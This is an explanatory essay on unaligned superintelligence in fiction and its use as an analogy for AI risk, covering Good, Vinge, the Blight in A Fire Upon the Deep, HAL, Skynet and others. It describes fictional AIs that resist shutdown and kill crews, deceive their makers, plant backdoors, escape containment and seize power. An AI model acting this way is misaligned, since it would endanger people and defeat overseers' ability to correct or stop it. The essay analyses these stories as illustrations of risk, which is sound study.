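# Unaligned superintelligence in science fiction and its use as an analogy for AI risk

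## What is an unaligned superintelligence, and where did the idea come from?

An unaligned superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human, whose goals leave out or override the interests of the people it affects. The mind is a machine in nearly every version of the idea. Writers have imagined machines displacing humanity since the nineteenth century, and since the 1950s mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued about whether anyone could build a superintelligent machine and what it would do. The fullest portrayal in fiction is probably the Blight, a hostile intelligence that human researchers release from an old archive in Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). People who think artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous often use such stories to explain why, and some of their critics reply that the fear itself comes from novels.

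### The basic terms

A *superintelligence* is a mind that far surpasses the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. A machine that outdid the best physicists, generals and negotiators at their own work would qualify, but a program that can only play chess would not, even if it beats every grandmaster.

Writers define superintelligence differently. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), two researchers who worked on the risks of advanced AI, had in mind systems that far surpass humanity as a whole. This is a higher standard than surpassing the most intelligent person alive, because humanity as a whole has laboratories, libraries and billions of minds. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called a mind like ours that runs very fast "weakly superhuman" and one that is better in kind "strongly superhuman". He admitted that it is hard to say what a strongly superhuman mind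 would be like. To illustrate the difference, he doubted that a dog's mind run at enormous speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. He thought most speculation was only about the weakly superhuman kind.

A superintelligence is *unaligned* if it pursues goals that leave out or override the interests of the people it affects. An example is a machine whose only goal is to compute more digits of pi, and which takes over the world's power stations to do it. The definition covers everyone the machine affects, not just its owner, so a machine that faithfully carried out a dictator's plans would be unaligned even though he controlled it perfectly.

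"Intelligence" here means how well a mind achieves its goals, whatever those goals are, so a very clever mind need not find the digits pointless. Some philosophers hold that a sufficiently rational being would come to care about the right things, but that is a substantive claim about ethics and motivation, and it does not follow from the definition of intelligence.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to seek power, resources and its own survival. A machine that wants to cure cancer and a machine that wants to win at chess will both fail if somebody switches them off, so both have a reason to prevent it. Neither machine needs to fear death or crave power for this to hold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the claim, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the standard treatment of the subject. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book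 and found it clearer and more rigorous than earlier literature. People sometimes overstate the claim, which is only about reasons. A reason can be slight, as it would be for a machine with a small task it can finish quickly, or the machine's other goals can outweigh it.

### Hatred, indifference and literal-mindedness

Discussions of dangerous machines often conflate several different failings. A machine that hates people wants them to suffer or to be gone. An indifferent machine has no such goal, but harms people in pursuing something else, as a builder harms ants when he pours a foundation where they live. A machine that takes instructions too literally does what someone asked for in words but misses what they meant. For example, if told to reduce a hospital's waiting list to zero, it might delete the names.

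Hatred makes the better villain, but it is the hardest of these to produce by accident, because something has to make the machine hostile. Indifference requires only an omission, so the serious arguments about AI risk mostly rest on it, with instrumental convergence explaining how it leads to harm. A literal-minded superintelligence would presumably understand what the hospital wanted, so its failure would not come from stupidity. Understanding a wish does not make it one's own goal, and the machine in the example has only the number as its goal.

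These problems call for different remedies. A better-worded instruction would have saved the hospital's patients, but it would not help with a machine that had never acquired the goal its makers intended. If a machine hated people because they had mistreated it, as happens in many stories, the remedy might be to treat machines better.

### From Butler to Good

The worry that machines might supplant humans predates the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman then living in New Zealand, sent a letter headed *Darwin Among the Machines* to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. He noted that machinery had developed far faster than animals and plants, and asked where the trend would end. He suggested that we "are ourselves creating our own successors", a phrase quoted in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on the history of the idea. Butler says in the preface to *Erewhon* (1872) that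 this letter was the first part of the novel to be written. In the novel, the people of a remote country have given up their machines and keep the old ones in a museum. Butler's machines would need people to feed and repair them, and he expected them to treat humans without malice, about as well as humans treat their livestock.

Malice became part of the idea with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920, which gave English the word "robot". In the play, a factory makes artificial workers of flesh and blood, who revolt and kill every human being but one. The robots are not much cleverer than the people they kill, so the play contains no superintelligence by the definition above, but later writers borrowed the uprising. Čapek probably did not intend the play as a forecast. After George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton took part in a public discussion of *R.U.R.*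 in London, he protested that he "was much more interested in men than in Robots".

The missing element, machines that improve their own kind, appears in S. Fowler Wright's story *Automata* (1929), in which machines learn to design their offspring and humanity dies out. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a companion chapter to the one on Butler, notes that Wright follows Butler closely: he treats the takeover as the next stage of evolution, which only a war that wrecked the world's machinery could have prevented.

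Scientists took up the theme after the first electronic computers were built. In 1951 Alan Turing, a British mathematician and founder of computer science, warned that a thinking machine might think better than its makers. Even if they kept it subservient by turning off the power at the right moments, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). In another talk that year, Turing said he expected machines to take control at some stage, and he referred his audience to *Erewhon* for what that would look like. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, lists this talk as an early case for a rapid machine takeover.

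Over several years, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, turned the theme into an argument. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) observed that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the resulting explosion might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, which is the problem of alignment.

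Three years later, Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) described how this might happen. The hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a human baby would be a matter of expense, and a baby Newton would take only a small percentage more. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, a problem that anticipates instrumental convergence, and proposed letting the machine improve itself instead.

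A widely quoted definition comes from I. J. Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which describes an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

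Almost all of the later debate depends on that proviso. Good made docility a condition but did not show how to meet it. The condition is also awkward because the makers are supposed to learn from the machine how to control it. Good was not an alarmist, though, and the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

### Vinge's essay

Vinge thought that Good had correctly described runaway growth in machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that a machine of the sort Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

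In March 1993, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vernor Vinge argued that within thirty years people would have the means to create intelligence greater than their own, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He listed several routes: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the brain. He argued that once greater-than-human minds drive progress, they will create still greater minds in even less time, and the models people use to foresee the future will stop working. He called this point the Singularity. Because a colleague had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for thirty years, Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

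The forecast rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and Vinge acknowledged how much he did not know. At a 1992 workshop, most participants had estimated that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assume, so the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If the forecast failed, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, and the world would have some very powerful computers that never became aware.

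Vinge thought that if the Singularity could happen, it would. Every advance in automation, he argued, brings such large military and economic advantages that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first. He did not believe that the makers of a superhuman machine could keep it confined. Human extinction was one possible outcome and perhaps not the most frightening, and he asked his audience to think of the various ways people treat animals. Vinge still believed that people could influence the starting conditions. He hoped that amplifying human intelligence might be safer than building machines from scratch, but conceded that he could not show it was. By the end of the essay, he doubted that good and evil, as people now understand them, would fit the world he was describing.

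When Vernor Vinge wrote "The Coming Technological Singularity" in 1993, he taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and had been publishing science fiction since 1965. His novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* had appeared the year before and shared the 1993 Hugo Award for best novel. In the essay, he suggests that science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the Singularity as a practical difficulty, because their most careful extrapolations kept running into an "opaque wall". He cites Frank Herbert's *Dune* and two of his own stories alongside works on robotics, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind.

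Directly after his remark about docility, Good complained that hardly anyone outside science fiction makes the point, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. Vinge, himself a science fiction writer, left those sentences out when he quoted the passage. *I. J. Good*, a short online biography from You On AI, says that Good also advised Stanley Kubrick on supercomputers for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. So the people who first made the argument overlapped to some extent with those who told the stories. Critics who trace the fear to novels have a point about its history, but that doesn't settle whether the argument is sound.

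### Illustration, analogy and evidence

Asking what purpose a story or comparison serves in a text helps to judge that. Vinge's essay contains an example of each.

An *illustration* helps a reader picture a claim but gives no reason to believe it. When Vinge says that the change may come very fast, he mentions that it happens in a matter of hours in Greg Bear's story "Blood Music". This conveys what "fast" might mean, but it does not make a fast change more likely. Another version of the essay, *Technological Singularity*, leaves Bear's story, *Dune* and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics out of the argument and reaches all the same conclusions.

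An *analogy* does offer a reason, by likening one case to a familiar one in the respects that matter. In the rabbit analogy, humans surpass rabbits and do not serve them, so machines that surpass humans will not serve humans. Its strength depends on how alike the two cases are. Rabbits did not design humans or have any say in what humans want, but the makers of a machine might have some say in what it wants, so the analogy could fail even if it is worth considering.

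*Evidence* for a claim is an observation that is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The hardware trend is evidence because somebody measured it and it could have turned out otherwise, but it supports only part of Vinge's claim. Steady progress in hardware makes it more likely that computers will match the raw power of a brain. It is much weaker evidence about whether anyone will find the software that turns such power into a mind.

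The three are easy to confuse because a good illustration feels like a reason. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Will the future be like 2001, or will it be like A.I.?*, one participant suspected that vivid fiction raises people's estimates of a risk even when the speaker only wants to make the risk clear. He had also seen the opposite effect when he gave a talk on "berserkers", science-fiction machines that roam space destroying civilisations. Some listeners would not take the danger seriously, although they might well have worried about other threats to human survival.

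## How does the Blight take power in A Fire Upon the Deep?

The Blight is harder to portray than a berserker, which a writer can make frightening by listing what it destroys. The Blight thinks, and Vinge doubted that anyone could say what thinking is like for a mind so far above ours. Vinge (1992) admits this difficulty at the start of the novel: "How to explain? How to describe? Even the omniscient viewpoint quails." In matt.sh's *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep*, a long fan commentary, the reviewer takes these lines as Vinge speaking for himself before the story begins.

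Vinge typed comments to himself into the manuscript as he worked, and an annotated edition later made them public. He explains in *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep* that the comments made up about a quarter of the manuscript, and that many are cryptic or contradict one another. Beside a passage written from the Blight's side, he complained that he really did not want a Blight point of view, and added "too bad!"

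Vinge wrote a few pages of the prolog from the new mind's viewpoint. To suggest how fast it is growing, he makes each hour, and soon each second, feel longer to it than its whole life so far. It feels "things more, and less, than a human might feel", which he translates roughly with words such as elation, horror and relief. In one line he asked what emotion a fungus needs, since it simply spreads, but he cut the line because it clashed with a later description.

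As matt.sh points out, the story never returns to the Blight's viewpoint after the prolog. Readers see what the Blight does, but for everything else they depend on frightened characters, many of whom post their theories on a galactic network that cynics call the Net of a Million Lies. matt.sh estimates that about three in five of the characters' guesses are correct, though this looks more like an impression than a count. The prolog is therefore the best authority on the Blight, and the characters' later claims are worth checking against it.

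### The Zones of Thought

In the novel, Vinge divides the galaxy into four nested regions, the Zones of Thought, each with its own physics. A Zone's physics determines how fast ships and messages can travel and how intelligent a machine can be. EBSCO's reference article on the novel compares the shape of the Zones to a child's top.

In the innermost Zone, the Unthinking Depths, almost no thought is possible for animals or machines. Pham Nuwen, a human trader whose ship once strayed to the edge of this Zone, remembers the crew "staggering around at about IQ 60". He believes that he died there because he fooled with the life support system. (Aliens later recovered his frozen body and revived him.)

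The next zone is the Slow Zone, which contains Earth. Human brains work normally there, but nothing travels faster than light and nobody has built a true artificial intelligence. According to the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, people discovered these limits in a period called the Age of Failed Dreams. Vinge was less sure of the limit on AI. In a working note, he reasoned that a human-level machine ought to run in the Slow Zone, but that building one from scratch would take more computing time than civilisations there usually have before they collapse.

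Farther out, in the Beyond, ships and messages can travel faster than light and machines can match human intelligence. A network called the Known Net links hundreds of millions of worlds there, and much of the novel takes place among them. A truly superhuman mind, which the novel calls a Power, can be built only in the outermost Zone, the Transcend. Some Powers began as civilisations that moved up from the Beyond.

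These rules let people and superintelligences share a story. Humans still matter in the Beyond because the machines there are not much cleverer than they are, and the Powers rarely appear directly. John Clute, introducing the novel for its publisher, Macmillan, observes that whole civilisations in the upper Beyond tend to transcend and so disappear from the stories set below them.

The characters regard the Zones as a shelter. Ravna Bergsndot, a human librarian and one of the main characters, thinks minds like hers would probably not exist without the Zones. She compares the people of the Beyond to creatures deep in an ocean. The beings at the surface are superior but cannot effectively reach the deep creatures, although they fish and sometimes poison the upper waters. She calls a fish's view of humans a poor analogy for a person's view of the Powers, but the only safe one.

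matt.sh sees a further purpose in the Zones: they explain why one expanding mind has not already taken over the whole galaxy. He also thinks the ending proves that somebody made them. In the ending a device moves the boundary between two Zones, which shows that someone can alter them. It does not follow that someone made them in the first place.

### The release at the High Lab

The disaster begins just inside the Transcend, on a lifeless planet orbiting a dim red star. A small company from Straumli Realm, a human civilisation in the High Beyond, has found an archive there that dropped off the galaxy's networks perhaps five billion years ago. Its members are programmers who work as archaeologists, and they bring their families to the settlement, which they call the High Lab. Their fairly cautious plan is to spend one to five years writing their own protocols by hand, skim the top of the archive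 for a few valuable secrets, and then sell the location.

The Straumers who release the Blight want to get rich, and no worse motive appears in the prolog. In an early draft, Straum was an empire that unleashed the Blight in a desperate attempt to avoid losing a war, but Vinge found that version weak and abandoned it. The book's blurb in the library app Libby still describes a "warring" Straumli Realm that uses an ancient artifact as a weapon. The published prolog has no war, and Vinge worried in a note that he was being too hard on people who seek wealth.

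The archive stores information but has no machinery of its own, so nothing can happen until somebody builds something. To read further into it, the researchers follow the recipes they find, first for data structures and then for a local network faster than anything on Straum. They add nodes to the network and modify them using other recipes. They had meant to rely on their own "clean and benign" automation, but by the end their computers are only front ends to machines that the archive described.

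Pham later asks how the researchers failed, since they put their lab far from home and could have stopped as soon as the work departed from the records. Blueshell, an alien trader, answers that such caution is enough in the lower parts of the Beyond, however sophisticated the threat, but not in the Transcend. There are countless recipes for exploiting the Transcend safely, but nobody can examine them properly anywhere else, and they become sentient when they run on devices of their own design. Anyone who tests such a recipe has therefore already built what the test was supposed to detect.

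Civilisations keep taking the risk because, as Blueshell says, the side with the better computers can win almost any economic or military contest. Vinge made the same argument about nations and companies in his essay the following year.

Ravna then draws on a hundred similar cases to reconstruct what probably went wrong. She supposes that the new devices leaked onto the lab's network, distorted the information there, made the most careful staff look incompetent, and invented emergencies that seemed to call for more powerful devices with fewer safeguards. The prolog confirms that information was distorted, but it contains no sign that anyone's reputation suffered or that anyone responded to a false alarm.

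After about a year in Vinge's story, the local network has "transcended" almost without the researchers noticing. Two programs, copied a few weeks earlier from a couple named Sjana and Arne, hide inside the network, and most of what the reader learns about the Blight's methods comes from them. The Blight feeds the humans lies through every camera and in every message from home. When Sjana and Arne go down an unlit tunnel and press their helmets together to talk in private, it probably hears them anyway, if only through the dust at their feet. No supply ship has come for six months. The archive had suggested early on that stopping the visits would be a safety precaution, but the purpose was to leave the lab without help.

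Something may already have happened to some of the people. In an early chapter, excerpted on LibraryAware's page for *A Fire Upon The Deep*, a girl named Johanna recalls "people who were not quite the same" towards the end. She does not know why, and the prolog does not explain it.

Several researchers become suspicious. They put their children into suspended animation aboard a container ship and refit an armed frigate, claiming to be preparing for departure. The Blight knows about this and lets them continue, since it still has some use for them and is not quite ready to spread. It is more concerned that something is missing from the archive, either an ability it once had or something its enemies left behind. Then a routine search of the humans' records turns up an inventory entry for a quantum data container, which somebody loaded onto the frigate a hundred hours earlier. The Blight abandons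 its schedule and completes its growth within seconds.

By then both ships have taken off, and the Blight can reach the frigate only with a communications laser too weak to melt steel at that distance. The crew have refused all contact and shut down most of the sensors. One sensor has to stay on because it reports critical changes in the star drive, and the ship cannot jump safely without it. The Blight flickers the laser on this sensor. The ship's computer interrupts its work to handle the signal, which opens a backdoor that the Blight installed when it subverted the lab's equipment.

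The Blight's programs get aboard the frigate with milliseconds to spare and shut down its controls, but they cannot stop the jump its drive has already begun, and the frigate is lost. Meanwhile, the Blight barely notices as the container ship jumps to safety, carrying Countermeasure, the device that eventually defeats the Blight.

Vinge noted that some readers might find this scene inconsistent with later chapters, in which the Blight's fleet cannot take over the heroes' ship. He does not describe what becomes of the people left at the lab. They have a moment of horror as they realise that their fears were true, and he adds that the reality is much worse than they know.

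### From Straum to Relay

Straum is more than a hundred light-years from the lab, and it falls without an obvious fight. Blueshell and his mate Greenstalk, who had stopped there to deliver data, saw no violence, and their ship's records show no breach of security. Blueshell did notice a change in certain officers of the Crypto Authority, who behaved "as if they were somebody's, um, fingers". If he is right, the Blight had reached the people who guarded the realm's codes, which would be useful to an attacker that travels by message.

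A conquest this quiet is hard to make frightening. Vinge asked himself in a note whether he had shown too little of why such a takeover is a very bad thing, and one of his early readers answered yes.

The Blight gains time because observers misclassify it. The consensus on the Net is that Straum has created a "Class Two perversion", a malevolent Power that builds structures in the High Beyond to live off the societies there. Net records show about one a century, usually lasting about ten years. One poster tells nearby civilisations to expect great danger for the next thirteen years or so. Later, someone assures the others that the Blight is near its maximum expansion. Both forecasts assume the Blight will behave like earlier perversions, and both are wrong.

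Meanwhile the Blight spreads through ordinary communications. Straum sends out propaganda, and a site called Arbitration Arts begins to advertise communication services. According to a warning that matt.sh quotes, the Blight disabled the site's defences with "sapient Net packets", messages that are themselves intelligent programs. The parts of the site it converted then destroyed many of the parts it had missed.

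The warning advises anyone who has received such packets in the last thousand seconds to throw them away unread. If a site has already processed them, others must physically destroy it and everything on its local network, even if this means destroying solar systems. Survivors should route their messages through the Middle Beyond and translate them into a simple trade language and back. Presumably machines in the Middle Beyond are too limited to carry an intelligent attack, and an attack would be hard to hide in a plain translation. These measures make communication slow and crude, and the warning describes the safety they provide as only relative.

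All such advice has a problem, which the same writer half jokes about. If the packets have already run, the Blight is probably the one reading the message. People in the Beyond have few ways to learn about the Blight except through the network it uses to attack them.

Relay, where Ravna works, is one of that network's major hubs and handles about two percent of its traffic. A Power known as Old One has been renting much of Relay's capacity, largely to find out about the Blight. Old One has lasted eleven years, which is long for a Power, and the novel gives no sign that it expects to lose. The Blight then destroys Relay and kills Old One. As it dies, Old One tells Ravna through Pham that the attack on Relay was only a diversion and that the Blight is not a Class Two perversion. It can only guess that its killer is "something very old, very big".

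Old One's last act is to force part of its knowledge into Pham's mind. According to SuperSummary's *A Fire Upon the Deep* study guide, Ravna recognises the result as "godshatter", the novel's term for what a dying Power leaves in a lesser being. From it, the human characters first learn that the container ship from the lab carries something that can hurt the Blight. They set out in the *Out of Band II*, Blueshell and Greenstalk's ship, to find it.

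Other Powers die as well. Sandor Arbitration Intelligence, a military company that posts its analyses on the Net, counts at least three. It also reports that the Blight has tried to break into nearly every node in the top of the Beyond and has physically stolen several archives. Sandor infers that the Blight is searching for something, probably the remains of an enemy that defeated it long ago. The prolog supports this theory, because the newborn Blight remembers having lived before and worries about what killed it. Ravna and her friends don't know this, and Sandor's theory is one of thousands of messages they see.

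### The Skroderiders

Blueshell and Greenstalk are Skroderiders, a species that looks like small ornamental trees. Riders naturally stay in one place and form short-term memories poorly, so each uses a six-wheeled cart, called a skrode, that provides movement and short-term memory. The skrode's design is more than a billion years old, and Riders trade throughout much of the Beyond.

The Blight can take over any Skroderider through a weakness in its skrode, the cart it depends on to keep track of a conversation. The whole species has had this weakness for as long as it has used skrodes. A Rider cannot avoid takeover by being careful, the way someone might avoid an attack by refusing to open suspicious messages.

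The crew learn this during a stop at Harmonious Repose, where Greenstalk takes part in an ambush against them, fires on Blueshell's hiding place and then turns her weapon on him directly. After they escape, Pham locks both Riders out of the ship's controls. According to SuperSummary, Ravna argues that Blueshell helped them get away and is no traitor, and Pham replies that Greenstalk willingly led them into the trap.

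Pham has good reason to fear that the Blight could control Blueshell, but much less reason to think that it already does. Blueshell's conduct also counts against the idea. According to another part of the SuperSummary guide, he drives into a fire near the end to save Jefri, Johanna's brother, and burns to death. The word "willingly" is also doubtful, since Pham could not tell from Greenstalk's actions what she wanted.

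Because humans released the Blight, some posters on the Net claim that it spreads through humans and perhaps created them for that purpose. The Blight does work through a species, but not this one. Believers in the theory destroy Sjandra Kei, Ravna's home and the largest human civilisation in the Beyond.

### What the Blight wants

In the prolog, Vinge states directly that the Blight wants to survive, regain the dominion it held five billion years ago, and keep it this time. He suggests that a human might call its mood, once it feels safe, triumph or anticipation, but that "simple hunger might be more accurate".

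The Blight does not seem to hate anyone. It sees the escaping humans as microbes, slightly amusing until they threaten it, and when some get away, it does not mind losing them. By the distinctions drawn earlier, it is closer to an indifferent machine than to a vengeful one. Characters often call it evil, though, including the two programs hiding in the lab's network, which know it better than most.

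The novel doesn't explain why the Blight seeks dominion. Its goal is hard to infer from its actions because of instrumental convergence, since seizing territory and hunting down something that might destroy it would serve almost any goal. matt.sh proposes that the Blight seeks unity with all intelligence, which would fit its actions, but so would a desire for safety. The novel also leaves open who made the Blight and why a copy of it was in the same archive as the means of its defeat.

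Most Powers do not behave this way. Ravna says they can be malevolent, playful or indifferent, but nearly all have better uses for their time than "exterminating cockroaches in the wild". They rarely keep in touch with the Beyond for more than five or ten years before they lose interest, change into something else or die. Ravna suspects that intelligence itself is the cause, because it lets a mind change so quickly.

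If she is right, the Blight is dangerous partly because it lacks something other Powers have. Sandor sees no evidence that it is evolving internally and judges it "in some ways" less than a Power. A greater mind might tire of ruling the High Beyond, but the Blight may never do so, and Sandor fears a "stable necrosis" in which it is the only sentient being left in the region. Vinge's essay is mostly about minds that keep improving themselves, whereas the novel's Blight grows explosively at the start and then worries Sandor because it stays the same.

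### Does anyone survive inside it?

Sandor's phrase raises the question of what has happened to the people the Blight controls. One writer in the novel does not know but suggests that the Blight may have left nobody self-aware in its territory, only a vast number of bodies and machines that it operates remotely. matt.sh quotes this passage among others about the difference between capability and awareness.

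The prolog contains a hint to the contrary. One of the hidden programs pities the humans because they will all die, and the other replies, "Poor us; we will not."

The reply suggests that a mind can survive inside the Blight and dread it. This isn't conclusive, because the hidden programs are copies of people, and a person with a body may not share their fate. Old One, which should understand this better than a human or a Rider, says only that something is eating it alive.

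### Power without self-awareness

The Blight could do nearly everything described so far without being conscious. Early in the prolog, Vinge writes that self-awareness "is much over-rated". He says most automation works far better as part of a larger whole, and even a program with human abilities does not need to know itself. The processes in the lab's network could become self-aware, and "occasionally" need to, but they usually run without self-awareness.

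The two hidden programs are self-aware because they are weak. They have separated themselves from the larger mind so that it will not notice them, and the link between them carries hardly more information than a conversation between two people. Vinge says this narrow link forces them to be separately conscious. Parts of the Blight share information freely, so they presumably have less need to think of themselves as individuals.

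The fight over the frigate shows how little the Blight's power depends on awareness. The search that finds the missing container runs below the level of its "supreme consciousness", which learns of it only afterwards. The programs that board the ship have too little computing power to reach human intelligence, but they take over in an instant because they are fast and the backdoor is already in place. Without either advantage, a conscious attacker would have failed to stop the ship from leaving.

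To take a communications site, the Blight needs packets that can get in and copies that obey it. A captured Rider is useful because the Blight can direct its body. Pham experiences something similar when Old One's programs use his brain for hours at a time to study the pursuing ships. He says his self-awareness is "on vacation" while this happens. Afterwards he cannot remember what the programs did, although the results are sometimes worthy of a Power.

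Vinge leaves open whether the Blight is conscious. It panics when it discovers that someone has hidden blind spots in its mind, and it is relieved when it believes it has removed them, but Vinge puts a question mark after "emotions" when he introduces these feelings. The Blight would be no less dangerous to Ravna if they were not emotions.

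## Why do the machines in other stories turn against people?

Vinge never explains why the Blight wants dominion. Other writers usually give their machines a reason for harming people, and the reasons differ so much that a precaution against one would do nothing about another. Eight works cover most of these reasons. Not all of their machines are superintelligent. The computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, for example, seems about as clever as its crew, and one crew member defeats it.

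### Hatred

The most openly hateful machine in the genre is probably AM, in Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967). During a third world war, the great powers each build an underground computer because the fighting has become too complicated for people to manage. One wakes up, absorbs the others and calls itself AM. It runs the war until only five people are left, then keeps them in its caverns for 109 years to torture them.

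Ted, the narrator and one of the five, thinks AM hates people because they built a mind that could think but gave it nothing to do with its thoughts. AM cannot wander or belong anywhere, and it takes revenge on the species that put it in this position. AM declares its hatred at length, but the explanation comes from Ted, who is unreliable. He insists that AM has left his mind alone, which is hard to believe given how he talks about the others.

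AM needs people alive so that it can take revenge on them. They are not in its way once the war is over, and it has no use for them as material. When Ted realises that death is the only escape, he and a woman named Ellen kill the other three, and then he kills her. AM cannot bring the dead back. It turns Ted into a soft creature with no mouth that can no longer hurt itself, and he expects to stay that way indefinitely.

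Instrumental convergence doesn't predict that AM would feed five prisoners for a century, since a machine pursuing safety or resources would gain nothing by it. Ellison needs AM's hatred to explain their captivity, but not the killing that came before it. AM's makers built it to fight a war, and a computer with no feelings might have kept killing simply because that was its job.

### Protection

Jack Williamson wrote the novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947) after the atomic bombings left him worried that inventions made with the best intentions might end in disaster. The inventions in the story are the humanoids, robots that a single electronic brain controls from a distant planet and that follow one Prime Directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm".

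The main character, Underhill, sells a cruder kind of household robot in a small American town. When the humanoids arrive, he cannot compete with them, and they are soon running his house. At first this is only irritating. But almost anything a person enjoys doing could injure somebody, so the humanoids take over the driving and cooking and keep people away from anything sharp, hot or fast. They also count unhappiness as a harm, so if someone remains miserable with nothing to do, they operate on his brain.

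Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to be the humanoids' inventor. He tries to destroy their central brain with a long-range weapon he has built in secret. The attempt fails, and the humanoids operate on him too. When he wakes up cheerful, Underhill assures the nearest humanoid that he himself is perfectly happy, and sits with his hands folded because he isn't allowed to do anything else with them.

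The humanoids see a person as an obstacle because he is a danger to himself. They bear no grudge against Sledge and are always polite to him. They have an instrumental reason to stop him, since they could not guard anyone without the central brain, but most of the harm comes from their efforts to protect people from themselves. They would have taken away everyone's tools even if nobody had ever threatened the central brain.

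Other writers imagined milder protective machines. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the computers that run the world economy quietly move their opponents into jobs where they can do no damage, and Asimov's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, thinks this is wonderful. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the defence computer Colossus uses the missiles its makers gave it to impose peace. Asimov and Williamson imagine rather similar situations and differ mostly over how much freedom is worth.

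### Self-preservation

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the film that Stanley Kubrick made with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter. Unlike the two waking crew members, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, HAL knows the real purpose of the mission. HAL reports that an antenna part is about to fail, but the astronauts examine it and find nothing wrong. They shut themselves in a pod, where they think HAL cannot hear them, and agree to disconnect HAL if it proves to be malfunctioning, but it reads their lips through the window.

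At that point the crew become an obstacle. HAL kills Poole while he is outside the ship, turns off the life support of three colleagues in hibernation, and refuses to let Bowman back in when he returns with Poole's body. It tells Bowman the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and disconnects HAL's memory piece by piece while HAL says it is afraid.

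HAL's remark about the mission is close to a textbook case of instrumental convergence, which would apply even if HAL did not mind being switched off. The film also supports a more emotional reading, since HAL pleads for its life. Clarke's novel of the same year includes both motives. HAL's orders to keep a secret conflict with its basic purpose of giving accurate information, and the strain leads to its first mistake. It then regards disconnection as death, because it has never slept and does not know that one can wake up again.

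*The Terminator* (1984) explains its machine's motive in a few lines of dialogue. Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, says that a network of defence computers became intelligent, saw all people, not only the enemy, as a threat, and decided within a microsecond to exterminate them. A nuclear war follows, and the machines hunt down the survivors, except for a few prisoners they keep to load the bodies.

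In the 1991 sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*, people attack Skynet first, whereas in the first film they are a threat only because of what they might do. When the network becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet fires American missiles at Russia because it expects the Russian response to kill its enemies at home, and three billion people die.

Neither version requires Skynet to hate anyone. Instrumental convergence explains why a machine would want to survive in order to do something else, but Skynet, unlike HAL, has no other visible goal. The films present survival as its final goal. The plot also relies on the assumption that killing everyone is safer for Skynet than hiding, bargaining or making copies of itself, which is far from obvious for a machine that depends on power stations and factories.

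### Indifference

Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) has very little plot and is written as a set of lectures by a supercomputer, with an introduction and an afterword by people who knew it. The American military has built a series of ever more powerful machines to plan its strategy, but the fourteenth has no interest in strategy or in America's position in the world. The army gives up on the machine, which goes to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and lectures to scientists for a while.

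Golem has a low opinion of its human audience. It argues that living things exist to pass on their genetic code, that evolution does not work for their benefit, and that human reason is a by-product. It says that if people want to go much further, they will have to give up being human in the ordinary sense. It also denies that it is a person. Eventually it stops speaking, as an even more powerful machine called Honest Annie already has, and the people who knew it can only guess where it has gone.

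Lem's book is a useful exception to stories in which machines turn against people. Golem is clearly a superintelligence whose interests leave humans out, but it does them no significant harm. In the lectures, people never become an obstacle to Golem or a material for it to use. Indifference is harmful only when the indifferent party wants something people need or when people could stop it, and Golem mostly wants to think about things people can't follow.

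In *Accelerando* (2005), Charles Stross describes machines that do want something people need. Companies become software that trades with other software faster than any human can follow. The descendants of this software, which the humans call the Vile Offspring, run an economy that nobody can join without ceasing to be recognisably human. This economy depends on computation, which requires matter, so the Vile Offspring take apart the inner planets and build the pieces into shells of computers around the sun.

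People first lose their livelihoods, then the ground they live on. Many escape to cities floating in Saturn's atmosphere, where some of them plan to leave the solar system. The Vile Offspring do not bother to hunt them. Stross's humans are roughly like the ants in the builder's foundations, except that they understand what is happening and can move.

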